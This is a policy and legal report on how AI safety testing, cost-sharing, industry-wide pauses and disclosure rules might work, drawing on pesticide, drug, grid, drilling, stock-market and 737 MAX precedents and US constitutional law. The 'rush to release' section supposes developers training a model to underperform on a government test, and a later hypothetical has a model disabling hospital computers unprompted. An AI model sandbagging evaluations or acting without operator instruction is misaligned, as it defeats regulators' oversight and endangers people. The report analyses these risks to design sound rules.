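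In the Center for Biosimilars' interview *Scott Lassman* (2017), a drug lawyer said that a waiver allowing a separate system mainly burdens pharmacies and other health providers, which have to deal with two programmes. He thought the FDA lost little, since helping companies agree on one system took at least as much work as reviewing two. Congress still had good reason to accept some duplication. A waiver stops a brand-name company from blocking a competitor by refusing to agree, which also gives the company more reason to offer fair terms for a shared system.

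The same problem could easily arise in AI testing. Suppose a law barred a new developer from releasing a frontier model until it joined a testing programme run by the existing developers. Those developers could demand a large fee for their test data and spend months negotiating it while the newcomer's model went out of date. FTC chairman Ferguson's complaint about "moat-digging" would be fair in that case. A newcomer should be able to use a public laboratory instead, or submit comparable tests of its own.

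The comparison with AI is limited. A generic drug is a copy, and its maker needs the brand-name manufacturer's cooperation to run the same programme, whereas a developer with an entirely new model can do most safety tests without any rival's data.

### Electricity standards before and after the 2003 blackout

Electricity companies depend on one another more directly than AI developers or drug companies do. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, points out in its *Reliability Explainer* that a problem hundreds of miles away can cause a blackout. One careless company can therefore cut off its neighbours' customers.

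For decades, the electricity industry handled grid reliability voluntarily. After a huge blackout in 1965, it formed a council, which later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write reliability standards for the North American grid. NERC relied on peer pressure and self-interest to get companies to follow its standards, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), an article by two FERC lawyers.

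The council itself decided this was not enough. In 1997 a panel it had appointed recommended mandatory standards, because companies that had once cooperated were starting to compete. By 1999 a broad coalition of industry groups supported draft legislation. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, but none passed.

On 14 August 2003 more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that several companies' violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Congress still took two more years to act. One energy bill stalled in the Senate because of an unrelated argument about a fuel additive, according to Electricity Forum's *Utilities Still Fumbling a Year After Blackout*.

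In the meantime FERC relied on its existing powers. Companies that provide transmission had to follow "Good Utility Practice" under their tariffs, and in February 2005 FERC declared that this included NERC's new standards, as FMLink's *FERC requires compliance with new reliability standards* (2005) reported. This made the voluntary standards binding on those companies.

#### The mandatory system

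The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 replaced this improvisation with a direct order. It gave FERC authority over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", as quoted in Power Magazine's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming. Are you ready to comply?* The standards apply to any company that uses or runs part of the high-voltage grid, even if it has done nothing wrong and hasn't applied for a licence.

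The act left most of the technical work to the industry. FERC chose NERC as the official standards body. NERC drafts the standards after public comment, FERC approves them or sends them back, and NERC enforces them under FERC's oversight. A company that breaks a standard can be fined, and the act originally capped the fine at $1 million a day for each violation.

NERC must allocate its reasonable fees fairly among electricity users, and FERC reviews its budget. Companies must pay for their own compliance, though regulated utilities can often recover that cost through customers' bills. NERC publishes lessons from past disturbances, generally without naming the company involved, so that others can learn from a fault without embarrassing the company that had it. It also keeps sensitive details of the grid's weaknesses out of public documents.

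FERC approved the first 83 mandatory standards in March 2007, as its *Statement* (2007) announced. They came into force that June. The process took less than two years, largely because NERC already had standards that engineers understood.

Nobody can easily say how many blackouts the system has prevented. Ten years later, Power Magazine was still asking whether the benefits were worth the cost of compliance. First and Faugust are more positive and describe a gradual move from rigid rules towards closer attention to the most serious risks. Since the standards became mandatory, North America has had no cascading blackout as large as the one in 2003, but such blackouts were already rare.

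The standards also protect people only against the dangers they cover. In February 2021 cold weather shut down power plants in Texas and nearby states, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost electricity. Officials had recommended better winter preparation after a similar cold spell in 2011, but FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards only after the 2021 disaster. In September 2026 it was still studying how the grid performs in extreme cold, according to FERC's *Recent Highlights*.

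#### Could AI standards develop in the same way?

Like the electricity companies early on, AI developers have voluntary commitments and an industry body, and some of their leaders have asked Congress to make cooperation compulsory. The electricity companies waited eight years for a law after their own panel recommended one, even though they agreed much more broadly than AI developers do on what it should say.

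They also had an easier job once the law passed. Overgrown trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout, and an inspector can measure the distance between a branch and a wire. No equally simple measurement shows whether a model will deceive its users. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to fine developers, the body could enforce rules on incident reports and record-keeping fairly soon. Standards for dangerous capabilities would take longer, because researchers still disagree about what many of the tests prove.

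Another difference is that a utility with a local monopoly can usually charge its customers for a new safety measure without losing them to a rival. An AI developer can do this only if its competitors have to pay for the same measure.

### What happens when companies cannot agree

Pesticide, chemical and drug companies must meet their safety duties to be allowed to sell a product. This gives them a strong incentive to comply, and the regulator does not have to work out how large a fine would be enough. But a company can always avoid the duties by giving up the product. Bergeson and Hutton report that EPA completed reviews of 13 older pesticides in the 2003 fiscal year, and that companies voluntarily cancelled four of them. A small company might leave only because it cannot afford the tests, so dividing the cost in a way that ignores company size can reduce competition without making anyone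 safer.

Only the electricity rules are mainly direct orders, which makes sense because a city can't go without electricity while the regulator waits for the power company to comply.

The schemes also differ in what happens if the companies can't settle an argument about money.

| Scheme | What happens if there is no agreement | Who loses from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | An arbitrator sets the payment | A newcomer can sell in the meantime, and the data owner gets paid later |
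| EU chemicals | Equal shares; ECHA can grant access to animal studies | Mostly the newcomer, until ECHA decides |
| Drugs before the CREATES Act | No agreed system, unless the FDA grants a waiver | The generic company and its future customers |
| Drugs since the CREATES Act | The generic company can use a comparable system | Pharmacies that have to deal with two systems |
| Electricity | NERC allocates its fees, with FERC's approval | Nobody gains an exemption by arguing |

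Having a formula for splitting costs seems to matter more than which formula it is. Equal shares, market shares and an arbitrator's judgement can all produce a tolerable result, and companies often settle when they can predict what will happen if they don't. The old drug rules worked badly because they required an agreement but let one company profit by blocking it.

For AI, a regulator could set a date for the tests and let the developers argue about the cost afterwards, as Syngenta and Drexel did, so that disputes over price wouldn't delay the tests. If a developer refused to pay, the regulator could bar it from using the shared results to support a release. If the owner of a test refused to license it, the other developers could use it anyway and pay a price set by an arbitrator.

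## When do regulators make a whole industry stop at once?

When something goes wrong elsewhere, regulators occasionally stop companies that have broken no rule. This is harsher than the Environmental Protection Agency's practice of suspending a pesticide when its maker has failed to supply data. The US government stopped offshore drillers in 2010, and aviation authorities stopped every airline from flying the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Stock exchanges halt trading whenever prices fall far enough.

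### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling new deepwater wells, which his department defined as those in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits, but wells already producing oil could continue.

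At least 19 companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs at the time. Salazar had some power to stop them, because federal law allows his department to suspend offshore operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. The dispute was mainly about whether he had justified using that power on every company.

#### Why a judge blocked the order

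Hornbeck, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined it. Two weeks later a federal judge in New Orleans temporarily blocked the order. His opinion, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Feldman, 2010), explained that a court can't overrule an agency just because it would have chosen differently, but the agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and what it did.

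Feldman could not find one. The department's safety report dealt with the Deepwater Horizon and did not analyse the danger from the other 33 wells. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. Most of the rigs on those wells had passed an inspection since the explosion. The report discussed the risks of drilling deeper than 1,000 feet, yet the order applied from 500 feet. The department also pointed to studies in which some blowout preventers (the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency) had failed to cut through pipe, but it didn't explain what those failures showed about drilling at 500 feet.

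He also saw no sign that Salazar had considered anything milder, such as suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules.

A misleading sentence in the report's summary made things worse for the government. After recommending the moratorium, the summary stated that seven experts had peer-reviewed the report's recommendations. The experts had reviewed 22 safety recommendations, but nobody had asked them about a six-month halt, and several publicly opposed it. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traced the problem to White House edits that came back to the department at two or three in the morning. Officials said they had not meant to mislead. Salazar apologised, and the experts who spoke to investigators accepted that it was a mistake. But by then the sentence had given Feldman a reason to distrust the whole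 process.

#### The second order

Salazar withdrew the order on 12 July and issued another, with much fuller reasons, that stopped essentially the same drilling until 30 November. *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (Salazar, 2010) defined the halt by the type of blowout preventer and rig rather than by depth, and relied on three risks that the whole industry shared.

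- **Equipment.** Only a few companies made blowout preventers, and they used standardised parts. New tests had just found faults in the ones on BP's relief wells, so the problem was probably not confined to a single rig.
- **Containment.** After more than 80 days, and with help from other oil companies, BP still had not stopped the leak. Nobody else had a better method ready.
- **Clean-up.** Most of the available ships and crews were already working on BP's spill. At a meeting on 28 June, industry representatives could not assure officials that anyone could deal with a second one.

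He also argued that passing an inspection was weak evidence that a rig was safe. Inspectors had found no infractions on 27 of the 29 rigs they visited after the spill, but the Deepwater Horizon had passed its most recent inspections too.

This time Salazar considered and rejected three alternatives: having no suspension, exempting the kinds of drilling that the industry considered less risky, and ending the suspension early for companies that met set criteria. He would have liked to set such criteria, but he did not yet know enough to write them. Instead he ordered a report by the end of October and promised to lift the halt early if the report showed an acceptable margin of safety.

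This was a much better answer to Feldman than the first order. In *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*, the law professor Holly Doremus (2010) thought that the courts had been wrong about the first order and that the second should survive a challenge. Salazar lifted the halt on 12 October, which ended the case in practice, so no court ever ruled on the second order. Feldman later held the government in contempt for how it had got round his injunction and awarded the companies about $530,000, but an appeals court reversed him. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Southwick (2013) noted that Feldman had never ruled on the companies' other argument, that the law did not allow a six-month halt to all drilling.

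The injunction does not seem to have restarted much drilling either. Six days after Feldman's ruling, a senior official told industry representatives that the department intended to impose a second moratorium, and one representative took this as a warning not to spend money on resuming drilling. A developer that won a similar injunction might keep its model off the market if it expected another order within weeks.

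#### What ended the halt, and what it cost

By October BP had sealed its well, which freed many of the clean-up ships. The Department of the Interior had issued new rules on well design and blowout preventers, and major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a containment system. The department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* still set conditions. Before drilling, each operator needed enforceable commitments that containment equipment would be available promptly, and its chief executive had to certify that the operator had complied with all the rules. Inspectors also planned to visit each operation before it resumed. The halt therefore gave drillers a reason to arrange containment equipment that few of them would have paid for alone.

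Estimates of the cost of the 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium differ by a factor of about two. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by a group of federal agencies published by the Department of Commerce, projected that the halt would temporarily reduce Gulf Coast employment by up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, including about 2,000 on the rigs. It also projected that drilling companies would spend $1.8 billion less over six months and that oil production would fall by about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, though companies could still extract that oil later.

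The economist Joseph Mason put the loss from the deepwater drilling moratorium at 19,536 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010). The institute represents oil companies and had an obvious interest in the larger number. But Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* points out that the agencies reached their lower estimate by assuming that each dollar of lost spending would have only 40 to 60 percent of the usual effect on the wider economy. Without that assumption, their method gives about 20,000 lost jobs, close to Mason's figure.

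The agencies had some evidence for a lower estimate of job losses, because most drilling companies had kept their crews on the payroll. By mid-September, only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefits that they attributed to the moratorium. But that figure leaves out the self-employed, and the spill clean-up was creating jobs in some of the same places. The true loss was probably well below 20,000, but nobody could say by how much. The agencies did not try to estimate the moratorium's benefit, which depends on the chance that another well would have blown out that summer.

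### Stock-market circuit breakers

Salazar took more than five weeks to order his halt and another six to explain it properly. US stock markets can halt trading within a second because the exchanges have agreed in advance when to do so.

All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 percent causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day. The two shorter halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close. The halts take effect automatically under rules that the exchanges write and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves.

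The rules date from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that the markets for shares, options and futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) had behaved as a single market, so any halt had to cover all of them. If only the New York Stock Exchange closed, frightened investors could sell the same shares on another exchange or sell index futures in Chicago. Prices would keep falling there with fewer buyers, and the closed exchange would lose business. Exchanges solve this problem, which a developer that pauses alone also faces, by stopping together.

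#### March 2020

The breaker had stopped the market only once, in 1997, before the Covid-19 pandemic. It then did so four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6 percent |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5 percent |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0 percent |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2 percent |

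A working group of exchanges and financial firms reviewed the four days and concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were partly judging their own rules, and nobody can know what would have happened on 9 March without a halt. The breaker gives people 15 minutes to find out what is happening and look for buyers, but it does not prevent a crash. On two of the four days, prices finished well below the level at which trading had stopped.

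#### China's four days

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit both limits. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index fell the remaining 2 percent in about seven minutes. On 7 January it hit both limits again, and the market closed after roughly 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

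They said it had caused a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell as a threshold gets closer. For example, someone might plan to sell shares this afternoon to pay a bill tomorrow. If the index is down 6 percent and the market will close until morning at 7 percent, waiting is risky, so this person sells immediately. If thousands of people do the same, they push the index to 7 percent, even though many would otherwise have waited and some might have changed their minds.

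China's limits made this especially likely because they were only 2 percentage points apart and the second closed the market for the day. In the American market, the second limit is 6 points beyond the first and halts trading for only 15 minutes.

#### Is the magnet effect real?

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders may sell earlier if they fear a trading halt, which makes prices more volatile. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, presents a model in which a circuit breaker can also make the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it.

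The evidence from real markets is less clear. The halt of 27 October 1997 fits the theory quite well. The Dow fell 350 points that day, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the index fell another 200 points in under 25 minutes and reached the limit that closed the market for the day. The exchanges later set the limits much further apart. In Taiwan, where each share had its own daily price limits, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence that prices fell faster near the lower limit, the one that matters in a panic.

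March 2020 is evidence against a strong effect in America. On 16 March the index ended within about a percentage point of the 13 percent limit but never reached it, as it probably would have if thresholds strongly attracted prices. In China, a weakening currency and the approaching end of a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders gave investors other reasons to sell that week. The breaker probably made both days worse, but it did not cause the panic alone. The effect seems to depend on how much a trader loses by being caught in a halt, so short halts and widely spaced limits keep it small.

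#### A rush to release

An AI law with a fixed trigger could cause a similar rush. Suppose all new releases must stop for six months once any company's model scores 80 out of 100 on a government hacking test. The best score is 74 and is rising by about 3 points a month, so the pause would begin in about two months. A developer planning to launch in three months has a reason to launch in one instead, and it can save time only by cutting safety testing. Several companies would release models with less testing than usual just before the pause began.

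Developers can't move as fast as traders, since a launch takes months of preparation, but they would lose much more if they were caught in a pause. A developer can also influence its own test score, whereas no single investor controls the S&P 500. It might test a weaker version of its model or train the model to do badly on the test.

A legislature could remove most of the incentive to hurry by making the halt also cover models released in the previous 90 days. A developer that rushed its launch would then have to withdraw the model, which is worse than never having launched it. A shorter pause would also help, because if missing the deadline delayed a launch by two weeks instead of six months, few developers would skip tests to beat it.

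### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX case is narrower than the other two, because regulators grounded one model and let competing aircraft keep flying. It is also the closest of the three to a halt over faulty software. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. On both flights, an automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

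China grounded its 737 MAX fleet the day after the second crash. Britain, Australia and the European Union followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft in 2017, said that evening that it had found no systemic problem and had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft the next day, a few hours after Canada did.

The regulators mostly had the same facts but disagreed about how much evidence they needed. China grounded the plane, a new model, after two similar crashes in under five months. The FAA waited for data linking the crashes, which it got on 13 March, when refined satellite tracking showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways and investigators found physical evidence at the crash site. The FAA could have acted much sooner, although waiting for data is a reasonable policy when a grounding strands thousands of passengers.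 After the first crash, its own analysts had estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure.

About 387 aircraft stopped flying when countries closed their airspace to the 737 MAX. No treaty required the countries to act together, but each could refuse entry to a plane it considered unsafe. After the first few did so, the others came under heavy pressure to explain why they had not. Once most of the world had closed its airspace, an airline had little to gain from a regulator that still let the plane fly.

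#### What Boeing had to show

The FAA's order had no end date. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, once it had approved a set of repairs:

- MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree;
- it activates only once for each event, and pilots can always overpower it;
- airlines had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight with each aircraft before carrying passengers;
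- pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator.

Other regulators no longer relied on the FAA's judgment alone. Europe did its own review and approved the 737 MAX in January 2021. China approved it in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion. The aircraft returned to service without the fault that killed 346 people, and every regulator could see how the fault had been fixed.

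### Numbers or judgment?

A numerical trigger is quick, treats every company alike, and leaves no room to claim that an official acted on a grudge. It also leaves a company little to argue about in court beyond whether the number was right. These advantages depend on the number closely tracking the danger. A fall in share prices is itself what worries an exchange, whereas a model's score on a hacking test is only a rough guide to how much harm the model will do. The computing power used in training is easier to measure but is an even rougher guide.

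Officials can respond to dangers that a rule written in advance would miss. A rule written in 2009, for example, would not have included a shortage of clean-up ships. But officials may also hesitate, as the FAA did, or act first and find their reasons later, as Salazar did in May.

The two methods work better together. For example, a law could automatically stop all similar models for 14 days after a defined incident, such as a model disabling a hospital's computers without its operator's instruction. Officials would have those 14 days to decide whether to extend the halt and, if they did, to publish their reasons. A false alarm would delay each developer by two weeks, and the public would not be left exposed while a slow regulator decided what to do.

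How a halt ends matters just as much. Exchanges reopen after a set time, which suits a 15-minute pause but could end a longer one before anyone had fixed the problem. The 737 MAX grounding ended only when Boeing had met the conditions, so it protected passengers well but could have lasted indefinitely. Boeing knew roughly what it had to repair, but if nobody knows how to show that an AI model is safe, a halt that lasts until someone does may amount to a ban. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause has this weakness, since developers restart only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

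The July drilling order combined the two with a fixed end date, a report due before that date and a promise to lift the halt early if the evidence allowed. Salazar could have extended the halt, but only by issuing a new order with new reasons. Under this arrangement the government has to justify each further month, which seems right when most of the companies affected have done nothing wrong.

### Stopping developers whose models passed

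Suppose developer A's model helps criminals shut down a regional power grid. The model had passed all its tests before release, and so had the latest models from developers B, C and D. A regulator with statutory power to suspend dangerous models orders all four developers to stop new releases for 60 days. B sues and asks Feldman's question about aeroplanes.

The regulator's best reply would be evidence of a shared cause. If all four developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests in the same way, and A's model failed because of that method, the others may fail too. A new test that C's model also failed would be stronger evidence, like the faults found on BP's relief wells. But if A's staff had switched off a safeguard by mistake, the regulator would learn very little about B from the accident.

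The regulator would also have to explain why B's test results are not reassuring. This wouldn't be hard, because A's model passed the same tests before it failed. But that argument only covers the kind of failure the tests missed, so it wouldn't justify ignoring B's good results on, say, biological weapons.

The halt should then match the danger. If the model caused damage only because it could run commands on other computers, the regulator would need a separate reason to stop the release of a version that can't. It would also have to explain why it did not retest each model and suspend the ones that failed. It could answer well by saying that it doesn't yet have a test that detects the fault but expects one in six weeks, which would also give the halt an end date. Evidence that power companies could not cope with a second attack while they were still repairing the first would help as well.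 Any experts the regulator cites should have seen the order itself.

Developers would hold much of this evidence. A regulator that had never seen C's training methods could not show that they resembled A's, so a power to halt the industry would depend heavily on compulsory reporting beforehand. Even with those reports, a full record might take weeks to assemble. The letter that suspended Fable 5 gave no reasons, but export decisions are largely exempt from this kind of review. Under an ordinary safety statute, a regulator that had to act within days would have a stronger legal position if Congress had expressly allowed a short halt on preliminary evidence and required the full explanation only to extend it.

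## What constitutional limits would a US mandate meet?

Suppose Congress passed a law that clearly allowed a federal agency to test every frontier model, share safety findings between developers and halt releases. A developer challenging those powers would have to argue that the Constitution stopped Congress from granting them, because the developer could no longer argue that the agency lacked authority.

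Few lawyers would dispute that Congress can regulate AI companies. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court said that Congress could not use its power over interstate commerce to make people enter a market, in that case by buying health insurance. That limit would be of little help to frontier developers, who already sell to customers in every state. Their stronger objections would concern property rights, free speech, unreasonable searches or the transfer of public power to private bodies.

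### Property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If officials seize or occupy the property, they nearly always have to pay, even if the owner loses little. If they only restrict what the owner can do with it, courts weigh the owner's economic loss, the expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and the character of the government's action. This test comes from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building above a New York railway station, and owners usually lose under it.

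#### Trade secrets

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the pesticide case behind the data-sharing rules described earlier, Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency disclosing its studies and using them to assess rivals' products. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the studies. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, then considered what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each study.

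| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Possibly a taking, for which Monsanto could claim compensation |
| From October 1978 | Limited protection, with the terms of sharing set out in advance | No taking |

Congress could copy the 1978 arrangement by telling developers, before they submit anything, which findings the agency will share. A developer that then applied to release a model would have accepted those terms.

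Secrets that developers have already handed over are a bigger problem. Recent voluntary testing arrangements came with confidentiality rules much like those in the pesticide law between 1972 and 1978. If Congress ordered CAISI to show Google a report that OpenAI had supplied in confidence, OpenAI would have a good claim for compensation. It probably couldn't stop the disclosure, though, because the Court held that Monsanto's remedy was to sue for money afterwards.

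A recent ruling suggests that judges are reluctant to go further than *Monsanto*. Oregon makes drug companies report on their price increases, and the state can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. By December 2023 the companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to their trade association, and Oregon had published none. The association still argued that any publication would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), because the loss would vary from one secret to the next and courts should use the *Penn Central* factors. A judge who disagreed with much of the decision accepted this part, noting that Oregon had long had a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably have expected absolute secrecy.

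A developer that sues must also identify its secrets. xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing in part that the law was a taking. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block it. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially, but it did not allege that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI could correct this with better evidence.

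#### Raisins and union organisers

The Supreme Court has been much stricter when the government takes physical things. A programme meant to stabilise raisin prices required growers to set aside 47 percent of their crop in one season and 30 percent in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of more than $200,000. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that this was a taking and that the family did not have to pay the fine.

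The government could have supported prices by limiting how many raisins each grower sold. The Court accepted that such a limit might cost growers just as much, but said it would not be the same kind of taking, because under the Constitution the means matter as well as the result.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court extended the strict rule to access, holding that California had physically taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for health and safety inspections. If the government grants a permit or licence on condition that the owner allows reasonable inspections, it generally does not have to pay for the access. The inspections must relate to the risk and be roughly proportionate to it.

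Under *Horne*, the government cannot require sellers of an ordinary product to give up property in return for permission to sell it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," in rejecting officials' argument, based on *Monsanto*, that growers had accepted the raisin market's rules by choosing to enter it.

A frontier model that can help someone make a virus is much closer to a pesticide than to a raisin. A model trained with as much computing power but useful only for translation would be a harder case. Congress could avoid that case by tying the duty to dangerous capabilities as well as to the size of the training run.

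Compelled testing should therefore survive if it is a condition of releasing a dangerous product. Even an order to hand over a copy of the weights for a test looks more like Monsanto's studies than the Hornes' raisins, since the developer keeps the original. But if the agency kept the copy and used it to write its own software, it would be getting for free what customers pay for. An order to reserve a tenth of a developer's chips for government tests, without payment, would be closer still to the raisin programme. Congress could solve both problems by paying developers for the use of their models and chips.

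#### Pauses

A pause only delays a model's use and leaves the model with its developer. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even though people had acquired them lawfully and might have had no other profitable use for them. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, but suggested that halts of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

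If a three-month pause delayed a model expected to earn $50 million a day, the developer would miss about $4.5 billion in sales. The loss would be serious, but the developer could still sell its older models and would probably earn some of the money later, so it would be unlikely to win a takings claim under *Penn Central*. A permanent ban would give it a better argument, but as the Ninth Circuit noted, the Supreme Court has warned owners of goods, as opposed to land, that a new regulation might make their property worthless.

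### Speech

The First Amendment limits laws that stop people from speaking and laws that force them to speak. Whether such a law survives often depends on how closely a court examines it. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs a substantial reason and a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose. For some factual disclosures, it only has to show that the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

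#### Is an AI model speech?

In the 1990s the US government required an export licence before anyone could post strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish source code he had written. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning officials could stop publication in advance. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

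Peter Junger, a law professor, won a more lasting but more limited victory. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that the government can regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny.

Model weights fit this reasoning less well, because few people read them to learn what the developer thinks. A developer would have a stronger argument that the model's answers are speech, since they are in ordinary language and the developer shaped them through training. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts, and a developer could claim to make similar choices. It could also rely on its users' right to receive information. Courts have not settled the question.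 In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

If the answers do count as speech, the level of scrutiny would depend on the reason for the pause. Intermediate scrutiny would probably apply to an order that stops a model because it can break into computers, since that reason concerns what the software does. If the order stops a model because it explains how to grow a dangerous virus, a court might apply strict scrutiny, since that reason is at least partly about the content of the model's answers. Preventing an epidemic is a compelling reason, but the government would also have to show why the developer could not just block the dangerous answers. The Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about this in June 2026.

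A pause on training affects speech less directly, because the public isn't yet reading the model's output. Developers might reply that a government can also silence newspapers by rationing their printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on only a handful of newspapers. A law aimed at five AI companies might look similar. But Minnesota had no good explanation for singling out large papers, while Congress could point to the models' capabilities.

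Congress could reduce the risk further with the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made cinemas submit films to a censorship board before showing them. The Court objected that the board had no short deadline and that cinemas were not assured a prompt ruling from a judge. An AI law could give the agency, say, 14 days to decide and then require it to go to court. Anthropic's draft bill, under which only a judge can halt a model, would be easier to defend on this point than an open-ended licensing system.

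Testing raises few of these problems, because an official who gives a model two hundred hacking tasks is not telling the developer what to say. The developer has a stronger speech objection when the law also requires it to describe the danger in its own words.

#### Which disclosures can the government demand?

The rule easiest for the government to satisfy comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe costs. The Supreme Court said the state could make him add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about his services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that rule to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres tell patients about state-funded abortions. The notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial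 subject.

The Ninth Circuit has since decided several cases about reports by companies. These cases matter for AI because the court covers California, where many leading developers are based.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges said X would have to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State", as quoted by the think tank AEI. They applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the court applied strict scrutiny to a law that required companies to assess the risk of children seeing harmful material online. It reached the same conclusion, even though California argued that those reports went confidentially to the state.

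In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report their costs, their profits and the factors behind a price increase when a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price has risen by 10 percent or more in a year. The court treated the reports as commercial speech, which gets less protection, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It also saw good reasons to treat required reports to an agency more leniently than required messages to the public, because agencies could hardly function without filings such as tax returns and accident reports. In 2011, the D.C. Circuit applied a test close to the most lenient standard of review when investment managers objected to reporting their holdings to regulators.

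On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished factual data about a company's own operations from information about other people and from opinions. The right-hand column below gives the closest AI equivalents.

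| Climate disclosure | Ruling | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy | Probably valid | Test scores and incidents involving a developer's own model |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Probably invalid | Estimates of how customers use the model |
| Financial risks from climate change | Probably invalid | Forecasts of catastrophe |

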